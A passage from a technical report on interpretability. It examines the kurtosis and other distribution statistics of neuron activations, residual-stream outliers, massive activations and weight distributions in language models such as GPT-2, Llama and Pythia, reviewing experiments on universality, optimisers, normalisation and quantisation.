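| On-off, active 21% of the time | 0 | 0.64 |
| On-off, active 1% of the time | 95 | 0.85 |

The two statistics give similar results for the rare on-off feature but opposite results for the common ones, which have separate peaks but no long tails. The Wasserstein distance does not distinguish the flat uniform distribution from the heavy-tailed Laplace.

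### Neurons that recur across models

The best evidence that high kurtosis is a sign of a single role comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who tested whether models that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same neurons. They ran five such versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each neuron, they looked for the neuron in the other versions whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

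Some correlation would turn up even if neurons had no special status. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of them, which is roughly a random rotation. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. In one version of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

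The universal neurons had much higher skewness and kurtosis than others in the same layer. Their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive. The remaining neurons typically had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian. Many of the universal neurons had clear meanings. Some responded to one word, some to a comma just before the current token, and some to medical text or to places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

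The mixing formula helps explain why universal neurons would have heavy tails. In the model of Dravid and colleagues, if a feature supplies a share s of the variance of two neurons in separately trained networks, and the rest of each neuron is an unrelated mixture, their correlation is s. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means that the shared feature supplies half of each neuron's variance. If that feature is active 1% of the time, it adds 24 to each neuron's excess kurtosis. A shared feature active 21% of the time would produce the same correlation but add nothing to the excess kurtosis.

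Part of the association may come from how Gurnee and colleagues define universality. A random mixture of thousands of neurons reproduces a rare, narrow response poorly, so neurons with such responses are compared against a low baseline. A broad signal spread over many neurons remains in the mixture and raises the baseline. The definition therefore tends to select neurons that mixtures reproduce poorly, and these are likely to have heavy-tailed activations. This doesn't make the neurons' meanings less real, but it weakens kurtosis as independent confirmation.

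High kurtosis also doesn't rule out additional roles for a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find many near-duplicates among the universal neurons. One possible explanation they give is that the duplicates share a common feature, but each also represents its own set of rarer features. Features that contribute little of the variance would hardly affect the kurtosis.

The near-Gaussian majority of neurons is harder to interpret. Their shape could come from heavy mixing, rotated features, or features that are active much of the time. Some of these neurons may even have a recognisable main role, since a rare feature that accounts for a tenth of a neuron's variance raises its kurtosis only from 3 to about 4. This may partly explain why Cammarata found one main role for most of the GPT-2 XL neurons he sampled, even though most neurons in the smaller GPT-2 models look Gaussian.

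### Activations within one topic

A neuron that responds to several concepts might have a different range of values for each. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for such ranges in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and in three older models. They used five labeled text collections, such as news articles sorted into World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. For each label, they computed the distribution of every coordinate of the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, using the texts with that label. They call these coordinates neurons, but this report calls them residual-stream coordinates.

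Among texts with the same label, the values in the Llama model looked nearly Gaussian. The average skewness was within 0.01 of zero in all five collections, and the average kurtosis ranged from 3.16 for short texts labelled by emotion to 3.99 for encyclopaedia entries. Haider and colleagues also measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between each coordinate's cumulative distribution and a Gaussian's, and counted a coordinate as practically normal if the gap was at most 0.1. About 91% of coordinates met this threshold for the encyclopaedia entries, and more than 99% did for the other collections.

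That test is lenient enough that both the uniform distribution, with a gap of 0.057, and the Laplace distribution, with a gap of 0.062, would pass. The averages could also hide a minority of coordinates with very heavy tails, and Gurnee and colleagues found such a minority among MLP neurons.

The mixing formula predicts a near-Gaussian shape within a label for a coordinate that combines many features. "Business" is a topic that spans many features, since business articles differ in their companies, countries, length and style. If many such differences affect a coordinate, their sum will tend towards a bell curve. Residual-stream coordinates should show this even without superposition, because perpendicular features don't have to line up with individual coordinates.

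A coordinate's average value depends on the label. For the coordinates that Haider and colleagues rank as most important to a concept, the bell curves for different labels often overlapped little. When they tried to erase a concept, changing only the values in its range disturbed other concepts by up to 25 percentage points less than switching off the whole coordinate. Some of this advantage probably comes from changing fewer activations. Still, the results suggest that the size of an activation can carry information that a label such as "the business neuron" would miss.

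Separate ranges also affect the kurtosis over all texts. If the activations for two equally common concepts are Gaussian with standard deviation s and means +a and −a, the excess kurtosis of the mixture is −2a⁴/(a² + s²)², which is −0.5 when a = s. Two well-separated common concepts therefore lower the kurtosis below 3, whereas a rare concept far from the others raises it above 3.

### Neurons that separate similar inputs

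In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose activations are far from Gaussian, but interpreted them as the most entangled in the model. They examined Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, counting each output of every weight matrix in the MLP blocks as a neuron. Most neurons were close to Gaussian. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron had a Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian of 0.050, while the irregular neuron they show beside it had a distance of 0.524. They found a small group of these irregular neurons, which they call "Wasserstein neurons", in every MLP block.

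Sawmya and colleagues argue from superposition that these neurons are entangled. When features outnumber neurons, feature directions become more alike, so some neurons must produce very different outputs from similar inputs. To measure this, they calculate a neuron's "mapping difficulty". For many pairs of tokens, they divide the difference between the neuron's outputs by the distance between the input vectors, after rescaling both, and average the ratios. Neurons with a large Wasserstein distance also tended to have a high mapping difficulty.

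This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because mapping difficulty depends partly on the shape of the outputs. The rescaling divides each output difference by the median difference. If all pairs of inputs were equally far apart, mapping difficulty would be proportional to the mean output difference divided by the median one. That ratio is 1.18 for Gaussian outputs and 1.31 for Laplace outputs, so a neuron with Laplace outputs would score 11% higher than one with Gaussian outputs, even if its inputs were no more similar. Distances between real inputs vary, so this effect does not explain the whole correlation.

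Pruning, which sets weights to zero so that a model takes less compute to run, gives better evidence that neurons with a large Wasserstein distance matter. Sawmya and colleagues pruned 3% of the neurons in each MLP matrix of Llama-3-8B. Pruning the neurons with the largest Wasserstein distance reduced performance much more than pruning random neurons, and more than pruning those with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. Performance collapsed when they removed 95% or more of the weights of the neurons with the largest Wasserstein distance, but not when they did the same to random neurons.

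Sawmya and colleagues then sorted the inputs into 16 clusters and pruned a separate copy of each neuron for each cluster. Within clusters, the Wasserstein distance fell for 98% of the Wasserstein neurons, by a median of 42%. They interpret this drop as disentanglement. However, a neuron with one common on-off feature would show the same drop if the clusters separated inputs with the feature from inputs without it. The experiment shows that different groups of inputs produce different parts of the distribution, which could happen with one feature or several.

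Separating similar inputs also involves many neurons, not just a special group. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), a pruning study, tested a method that adapts each neuron's pruning to pairs of inputs that the neuron has to keep apart. In Llama-2-7B, the largest gains came from the neurons with the highest mapping difficulty, but the model kept improving as the method covered more neurons, until only those with the lowest mapping difficulty remained.

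### How far the two readings agree

Gurnee and colleagues and Sawmya and colleagues agree that most neurons have close to Gaussian activations and a minority do not. They disagree about what the minority is, and much of the disagreement comes from the word "entangled". *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the second group, treats entanglement as "complementary" to superposition. A neuron can separate closely related inputs without carrying several features.

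The two statistics also select different neurons. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Kong and colleagues made four lists of the top 1% of MLP neurons, ranked by Wasserstein distance, mapping difficulty, skewness and the size of excess kurtosis. They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Lists compared | Jaccard index across layers | Share of each list also on the other |
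|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance and mapping difficulty | 0.67–0.83 | 80–91% |
| Wasserstein distance and skewness | 0.24–0.53 | 39–69% |
| Wasserstein distance and kurtosis | 0.08–0.28 | 15–44% |

The lists of neurons with the highest kurtosis and the largest Wasserstein distance share more neurons than the roughly 1% expected by chance, so the two measures are clearly related. But in every layer, most of the neurons with the largest Wasserstein distance are not among those with the highest kurtosis.

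Many of the Wasserstein neurons also have recognisable roles. For one neuron in Pythia-1.4B, Kong and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens and picked the ten that the neuron separated most strongly relative to the distance between them. Most of these pairs involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both values were negative but differed in size, a difference that looking only at the strongest positive activations would have missed. Other neurons in the same layer separated "and" from other tokens, or numbers from everything else.

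To test whether models use these neurons for grammar, Kong and colleagues set the negative pre-activations of the top 1% in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to zero. On one test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. As a control, they did the same to the 40% of neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distance, which harmed overall text prediction about as much. Accuracy on the grammar test was 85.9% under the control, but the control did more damage on most tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The grammar result was similar in Mistral 7B. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3 8B, where accuracy fell from 84.8% to 78.6%, compared with 82.4% under the control.

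One feature may supply much of the variance in a neuron that separates function words or numbers. How often that feature is active could then explain why some of these neurons stand out by kurtosis and others by Wasserstein distance. A neuron for places in Canada is rarely active and its activations have a long tail, so both statistics are high. A neuron that distinguishes common kinds of word may be in each of its states on a large share of tokens, which gives its distribution several peaks, a large Wasserstein distance and an unremarkable kurtosis. On this account, both groups found neurons dominated by a few features, and heavy mixing is most likely in the near-Gaussian majority.

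This explanation fits the overlap between the lists, but the evidence for it is indirect. The examples with clear roles come mostly from one layer of one small model. A neuron with several peaks could also be responding to several unrelated features. The evidence that universal neurons have heavy tails comes from models with at most a few hundred million parameters, while the pruning and grammar experiments used models with seven or eight billion.

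Differences in architecture also complicate comparisons between model families. Kong and colleagues found that the irregular neurons they examined in OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, had one main peak below zero and a tail of positive values. In Pythia-1.4B, whose smoother activation function lets some negative values through, the extra peaks were mostly on the negative side. A difference in kurtosis between two families may therefore come from their activation functions rather than from how many features their neurons mix.

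Training produces the irregular shapes. In the Pythia models, the Wasserstein distance of the neurons that ended up in the top 1% rose sharply within the first 50 billion tokens of training. A study could track neurons in several models trained from different starting weights, and record each neuron's kurtosis, Wasserstein distance and highest correlation with any neuron in the other models. If the many-peaked neurons recur across models as reliably as the heavy-tailed ones, that would support the view that a few shared features dominate both, while a failure to recur would strengthen the case that the many-peaked neurons are mixtures.

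## Why do a few coordinates take extreme values?

The residual stream has heavy tails of a different kind from those of MLP neurons. In most language models, a few of its coordinates take values tens to thousands of times larger than the rest. These values interfere with quantisation, which saves memory by rounding numbers to a small set of levels. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the range from zero to the largest value into 127 equal steps. If the largest value is 200 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, the levels are 1.57 apart, and more than half of the other values round to zero.

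The same few values can push the kurtosis of a token's activation vector into the thousands. Most of the evidence suggests that this high kurtosis comes from how the model was trained and is a very weak indicator of how many features the model stores.

### Outlier channels and massive activations

An outlier channel is a residual-stream coordinate that is large at many or most tokens. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found about 150,000 values per sequence with magnitude above 6 in a model with 6.7 billion parameters, concentrated in six coordinates.

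A massive activation is usually much larger, but it appears at only a few tokens, such as the first token of a text, a full stop or a line break. Whether a token produces one depends much more on its position than on which token it is. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of the items produced a massive activation in that position, but they rarely did in later positions.

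The two phenomena can affect the same coordinates. In GPT-2 medium, some channels are unusually large at every position and largest at the first token. An average over all tokens would mix the two, so the most useful studies report the first token separately.

### One coordinate can determine the kurtosis

The previous section's example, with one coordinate fixed at 50 among m = 4,096, is a case of a more general formula. If one coordinate has the value a and the others have mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, the kurtosis over all the coordinates is approximately

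(κ + a⁴/m) / (1 + a²/m)².

If a = 200, then a²/m is 9.77 and a⁴/m is 390,625. With Gaussian values in the other coordinates, κ is 3 and the result is 390,628/115.9, or about 3,370.

| Value of the one extreme coordinate | Kurtosis of the whole vector |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 590 |
| 200 | 3,370 |
| 1,000 | 4,060 |

The other 4,095 coordinates hardly affect the kurtosis once a is large. At a = 200, raising κ from 1 to 100 changes it by less than 1. The kurtosis would be practically the same whether those coordinates contained noise, a thousand perpendicular features or a million overlapping ones.

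The kurtosis also has a maximum. A vector with only one non-zero coordinate reaches it at 4,094, just below the vector's width. A model twice as wide can reach about twice that kurtosis with a single extreme coordinate, so kurtosis is harder to compare between models of different sizes.

### Why the axes should not matter

Extreme coordinates are surprising because the residual stream's design favours no axis over another: one can rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the weights, as in the first section. If features had random directions relative to the axes, a large feature would spread over all the coordinates. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a feature with value 200 would add about 200/√4,096, or 3.1, to a typical coordinate.

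Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, turned this expectation into a test. The coordinates of a random direction look like independent Gaussian values, apart from the direction's overall length. A sum of such directions looks Gaussian too, so the kurtosis over one token's coordinates should average 3. A higher value means that the axes have a special role and form a privileged basis. A value of 3 does not rule out a privileged basis, because features that line up with the axes could themselves have Gaussian values.

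They applied the test to a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. The kurtosis was far above 3, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. Randomly rotating the same activations brought the kurtosis to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the part of the model or its training that distinguishes the axes. They tested layer normalisation, which rescales the residual-stream vector before each block. The standard version does not treat all directions alike, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They trained a model with a version that treats all directions alike, using one scale for the whole vector and no mean subtraction. The model performed equally well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

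Elhage and colleagues also tested whether rounding error was the cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large features in their own coordinates might help. But rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss. They also trained two models with random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks, one with the same rotation everywhere and the other with a different rotation for every read and write.

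Both models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with a single rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the axes in which the blocks computed. In the model with different rotations, only small tails remained. The outliers therefore seem to develop mainly when many layers compute in the same axes.

### The role of Adam

The strongest remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight updates when most language models are trained. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Adam keeps two running averages separately for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

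Adam's update depends on the choice of axes. If the gradient stays constant, Adam moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about η per step. A gradient of length 1 along one axis therefore gives a step of length η. If the same gradient points halfway between two axes, its components are both 0.71, but Adam still moves each weight by η, so the step has length 1.41η. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser, takes a step of the same length in both cases.

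Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, because they had not trained a model without it. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model to write children's stories, both with Adam and without it. The model's excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD and momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

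Because the losses matched, this is good evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model. Caples and Neuhaus leave open how Adam concentrates large values in a few coordinates. The result also does not show that replacing Adam is enough to prevent outliers in larger models with other designs.

### Attention to the first token

Massive activations often occur at tokens that receive a lot of attention. An attention head computes a score for each visible token, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, even when none of the tokens is relevant. The first token can receive this weight because every later token can attend to it. Tokens that receive a lot of attention in this way, regardless of their meaning, are called attention sinks.

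Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attention to Activation* that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 medium. When they trained a model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another, the fifth token became the attention sink. This supports the explanation that a sink depends on which tokens the others can attend to.

To let a head attend to nothing, they added 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

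softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)).

If three tokens each have a score of −4, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of ⅓. The new function gives each about 0.017, for a total of about 0.05. In a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2, switching to the new function reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, with no effect on convergence or performance.

Outlier channels remained, so Kaul and colleagues also changed the optimiser. Their OrthoAdam applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes and rotates that step back. It still adapts its step sizes, but along the rotated axes rather than for each weight separately.

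They computed the kurtosis of each token's coordinates in each layer, then averaged it over layers. The next table gives their results for two 130-million-parameter models, one in the style of GPT-2 and one in the style of Llama 2.

| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
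| OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the GPT-2 model, softmax-1 mainly affected the first token and the OrthoAdam optimiser mainly affected the other tokens. This supports the view of Kaul and colleagues that the two phenomena are unrelated and need separate solutions. The Llama model fits that view less well, because OrthoAdam had no effect there by itself but removed nearly all the excess kurtosis at every position when combined with softmax-1.

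Both changes together worked at every size tested. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a lower value means the model predicts text better.

| GPT-2 model size | Perplexity, before and after | First-token kurtosis, before and after | Other tokens' kurtosis, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.9, 31.8 | 314, 7.6 | 78, 7.0 |
| 130 million | 22.9, 22.8 | 515, 10.1 | 142, 7.3 |
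| 350 million | 16.4, 16.3 | 820, 3.1 | 162, 3.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 13.4, 13.3 | 1,657, 3.1 | 352, 3.0 |

The modification made quantisation much less harmful. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the largest model's weights to 4 bits, perplexity rose to about 3,578 in the standard version but only to 13.6 in the modified one.

In shorter training runs by Kaul and colleagues, changing the optimiser was not enough by itself to prevent extreme values. With softmax-1 and an axis-neutral normalisation, a 130-million-parameter model had a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 5.0 with SGD and momentum, and 3.0 with OrthoAdam. With OrthoAdam, the kurtosis was 323 when they restored the ordinary softmax, and 381 when they kept softmax-1 but used a separate normalisation scale for each coordinate.

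### Normalisation and other ways to remove outliers

The experiments on normalisation seem to conflict. Elhage and colleagues ruled it out as the cause of the outliers, yet with OrthoAdam, restoring normalisation's per-coordinate scales brought the outliers back. Both results make sense if several parts of training can each favour particular axes, because removing one then has little effect while another remains.

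He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found that outliers can nearly disappear even with Adam. They first measured the root-mean-square size sⱼ of each coordinate over many tokens, then compared the coordinates using

(1/m) Σ sⱼ⁴ / [(1/m) Σ sⱼ²]².

This measure equals 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size and approaches m when one is much larger than the rest. It is not comparable with Kaul and colleagues' kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian vector.

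He et al. found outliers with every kind of normalisation layer they tried, including one with no learned weights. They then removed the normalisation layers before the attention and MLP blocks. To keep training stable, they scaled down what each block adds to the residual stream and kept attention scores from growing too large, mainly by normalising each head's query and key vectors. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, their measure of outliers stayed at or below about 20, while its peak in the standard model was sometimes more than 100 times higher. Both designs reached a perplexity of 13.9. The runs were short, and the largest model in that comparison trained on about 4 billion tokens.

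Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained for much longer. They made three changes to a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters:

1. They replaced Adam with the Muon optimiser for most of the weights. Muon gives every direction in a gradient matrix roughly the same step size, and its step rotates with the axes.
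2. They used one learned normalisation scale for the whole vector.
3. They added a learned matrix after the token embeddings and another before the output head. These matrices can spread large values over many coordinates, which matters because Adam still trained the embeddings.

After 100 billion tokens, the standard model had an excess kurtosis of 1,819 and a perplexity of 11.4. With Muon alone, the excess kurtosis was still 1,575. With all three changes it was 0.04, and perplexity was slightly better, at 11.2. Park and colleagues then trained the modified model on a trillion tokens, and the outliers did not return. Training took about 2% longer than with Adam.

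*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), a study of training with 8-bit numbers, also kept kurtosis low by changing the architecture. It reports values orders of magnitude below those of a Llama baseline during a run of 420 billion tokens.

Attention sinks persisted in Park and colleagues' modified model even without outliers. In the standard model, the sink stood out because most other tokens had strongly negative attention scores. The modified model's scores were more balanced but could still produce a sink, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Heads can therefore direct attention to a sink without huge activations.

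### How a massive activation forms

Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLP blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. The values remain through the middle layers because the blocks in those layers add comparatively little to the same coordinates. Near the end, one or more blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them.

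The MLP blocks in these models multiply two linear functions of their input. At the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, this makes the output in an extreme coordinate approximately

λ(s·h̃)²,

where h̃ is the normalised input, s is a direction of length one and λ is a large number. Because of the square, an input whose cosine with s is 0.9 produces an output 81 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.1. All the extreme coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in almost fixed ratios.

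The first token reliably reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. Full stops and line breaks can behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

When one coordinate is extreme, normalisation shrinks all the others. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a typical size of 1. After normalisation to length √m, the extreme coordinate is about 64 and the others are about 0.064. The next block receives nearly the same vector whatever the text contains. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to implicit parameters because these activations act like constants that the model adds to its computation.

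Other 2026 papers differ on the details. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer, and links them to that layer's normalisation and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes them to a single channel in the input to an MLP block, and reports that they appear once that channel's value passes a threshold. It also claims that an earlier 2026 explanation holds for only a few models, so the exact trigger may vary between model families.

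Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs and settings. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
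| Let the current token control a gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 202 | 4.5% |
| Remove weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |
| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

The largest activation varies by a factor of about 250 across these models, while perplexity stays between 9.8 and 10.4. Massive activations and attention sinks also vary separately. The bounded function nearly removed the massive activations but made sinks more common, while leaving early positions out of the loss had the opposite effects.

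Massive activations appeared even in a model with only attention blocks, so they don't depend on the MLP design, though the largest in that model was 637. The squaring mechanism makes them larger, but other blocks can build them up gradually.

### Do outliers appear at 6.7 billion parameters?

Dettmers and colleagues linked outliers to model size. In their smaller models, values up to 20 times larger than those in other coordinates first appeared in about a quarter of the layers. These outliers spread to more layers as the models grew, and at around 6.7 billion parameters they abruptly spread to every layer and affected 75% of token positions.

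Setting the six outlier channels to zero in these models raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while doing the same to six random channels raised it by about 0.1%. The outliers also made simple 8-bit quantisation fail in larger models. Quantising a 13-billion-parameter model this way raised its perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, but perplexity returned to 12.45 when Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier channels at 16 bits.

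Later experiments found outliers in models with far fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, so that is not a minimum size for outliers. Elhage and colleagues studied them at 200 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues at 60 million, and Caples and Neuhaus at 12 million. These results do not directly contradict the narrower claim that outliers became widespread at about 6.7 billion parameters in the models Dettmers and colleagues examined.

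Size may still matter within a fixed training recipe. In Kaul and colleagues' unmodified GPT-2 models, the kurtosis at later tokens rose from 78 to 352 as the models grew from 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some of that rise could occur because the maximum possible kurtosis is higher in wider models. With softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, the kurtosis did not rise with size.

The training recipe has a larger effect than size in these experiments. At 1.4 billion parameters, Park and colleagues' changes reduced excess kurtosis from 1,819 to almost zero. At 7 billion, just above the supposed threshold, Sun and colleagues reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 by normalising each block's output and, within attention, normalising only the vectors used to compute the scores. These experiments did not include models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, so they don't show whether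 outliers are as easy to prevent at that scale.

The damage from zeroing the channels is consistent with these results, because a trained model may depend on its outliers even if a model trained differently would not need them.

### Kurtosis and the number of features

The clearest reason not to treat extreme kurtosis as a sign of superposition is that rotating the activations can reduce it from thousands to 3 without changing the features or their interference. Kurtosis over a token's coordinates therefore measures how the activations line up with the axes, not how many features share the space.

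In the training experiments, models with and without extreme kurtosis reached nearly the same perplexity, so the outliers cannot be necessary for storing the features on which that performance depends. Equal perplexity does not prove that two models store equal numbers of features, and none of these studies counted them. But if kurtosis measured the number of features, Park and colleagues would have removed almost all superposition from their model while slightly improving its predictions, which seems unlikely.

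A kurtosis near 3 is also poor evidence that superposition is absent, because coordinates are approximately Gaussian whether a hundred features or a million point in random directions.

Outlier channels might still carry some features. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the optimiser produces these channels and that they don't represent anything in the text, because the same channels are large whatever the input. But Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that directions found by sparse autoencoders align with outlier channels. If confirmed, this would show where some features lie, but not how many there are.

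Massive activations can also distort autoencoders' scores. Suppose a coordinate reaches 3,818 at the first of every 1,024 tokens and is zero elsewhere, while the other 4,095 coordinates have variance 1. That coordinate accounts for about 78% of the total variance. A dictionary with one entry that detects the first token could therefore explain most of the variance without representing anything in the text. Leaving out the first token would avoid this error, though delimiters with massive activations could still inflate the score.

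## What do the weights look like across model families?

Researchers can study an open model's weights without running the model on any text. Papers often call these weights heavy-tailed, which can mean any of three things. A few numbers in a weight matrix may be much larger than the rest. The matrix may stretch vectors far more along a few axes than along others. Or a neuron may strongly change the scores of a few vocabulary tokens and hardly affect the others. A matrix can have one of these properties without the others, and only some of them are related to superposition.

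### Are the entries Gaussian?

The simplest measurement treats all the entries of a matrix as one sample and ignores their positions. For almost any weight matrix in the GPT-2 models, a histogram of this sample looks like a bell curve centred on zero, without the obvious outliers seen in the activations. The learned scales in the normalisation layers are an exception. In block 5 of GPT-2 medium, they centre on about 0.45 and have a long tail towards zero.

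Training usually starts from random Gaussian weights, so trained weights may look Gaussian because they have hardly moved. Alternatively, they may have moved a long way in many small, nearly independent steps, whose sum tends towards a bell curve by the central limit theorem. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, compared the starting and final weights of five Pythia models. The MLP and attention-output matrices had moved far from their starting points, yet the distribution of their entries had kept nearly the same shape. Lack of movement therefore cannot explain the bell curves in these matrices. The central-limit explanation is still plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. One test would be to start training from non-Gaussian weights.

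Histograms are also a poor way to judge tails, because a bar for one entry in a million is too short to see. Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, therefore computed kurtosis for nine models, three of which handle only language. The averages were close to 3, so they concluded that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution.

However, they first discarded every entry more than three standard deviations from the mean, which removes most of the evidence for heavy tails. For a Gaussian, this step keeps 99.73% of the entries and lowers the kurtosis from 3 to 2.83. For LLaMA-7B, it kept 99.51% and gave a kurtosis of 3.02, so nearly twice as many entries as expected lay outside the limits. A Student's t distribution with ν = 20, which has an excess kurtosis of about 0.4, would give almost the same two numbers, so LLaMA-7B's weights are close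 to Gaussian but have slightly heavier tails. Only LLaVA-NeXT, a model for images and text, matched the Gaussian values exactly. Its values did not vary between matrices, and untrained weights would give the same result.

Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, fitted Student's t distributions to the weights of 30 networks, including image models, without removing the tails. A lower ν (degrees of freedom) means heavier tails, and above about 10 a Gaussian fits roughly as well. Many language models had an average ν between 5 and 8. LLaMA 2 7B had a ν of 6.8, which corresponds to an excess kurtosis of about 2. Dotzel and colleagues also designed a 4-bit number format with levels spaced for ν = 5. LLaMA 2 7B's average accuracy was 0.76% higher with this format than with one designed for Gaussian weights.

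A Student's t distribution can fit a weight matrix well even if no individual weight is special, because the t distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean and different variances. Rows that are each Gaussian but differ in scale would give the whole matrix heavy tails, just as a neuron's activations have heavy tails if they vary more in some kinds of text than in others. Combining several matrices has a similar effect, because their typical weight sizes differ.

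### Shape and scale by type of matrix

Ding separated these effects by fitting each matrix on its own. He used the Weibull distribution, which gives the probability that the magnitude of an entry exceeds x as

P(|w| > x) = exp(−(x/λ)^β).

The scale λ measures how large the weights are, and 63% of the magnitudes lie below it. The shape β measures how the magnitudes are spread, with lower values meaning a heavier tail. A Laplace distribution has β = 1 exactly. Ding's fitting method gives a Gaussian a β of about 1.20, although a Gaussian is not a Weibull distribution. The method leaves out the largest and smallest tenth of the magnitudes, so it describes only the bulk of the matrix, without outliers.

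Ding applied it to 12 models from seven families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The median β of the MLP matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model, very close to the Gaussian value. The query and key matrices, which compute attention scores, had lower values. They were lowest in the two OLMo models, where every attention head has its own key matrix. In models whose heads share key matrices, β was only slightly below the Gaussian value. The model families also differ in training data and many other ways, so sharing may not be the cause.

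The table combines the three studies. "Trimmed kurtosis" is kurtosis after removing entries beyond three standard deviations.

| Family | Size | Matrices | Statistic | Result | Gaussian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Not stated | All linear layers | Student's t, ν | 2.0 | Above about 10 |
| OPT | 125M | Second MLP matrix | Student's t, ν | 5.7 | Above about 10 |
| OPT | 125M | Attention and first MLP matrix | Student's t, ν | 8.8–13.8 | Above about 10 |
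| OPT | 1B | All linear layers | Student's t, ν | 6.7 | Above about 10 |
| BLOOM | 560M, 7B | All linear layers | Student's t, ν | 5.9, 10.1 | Above about 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7B | All linear layers | Student's t, ν | 6.8 | Above about 10 |
| Mistral | 7B | All linear layers | Student's t, ν | 1.7 | Above about 10 |
| LLaMA | 7B | All layers | Trimmed kurtosis | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | All layers | Trimmed kurtosis | 3.27 | 2.83 |
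| All seven families | 70M–14B | MLP | Weibull β | 1.19–1.20 | 1.20 |
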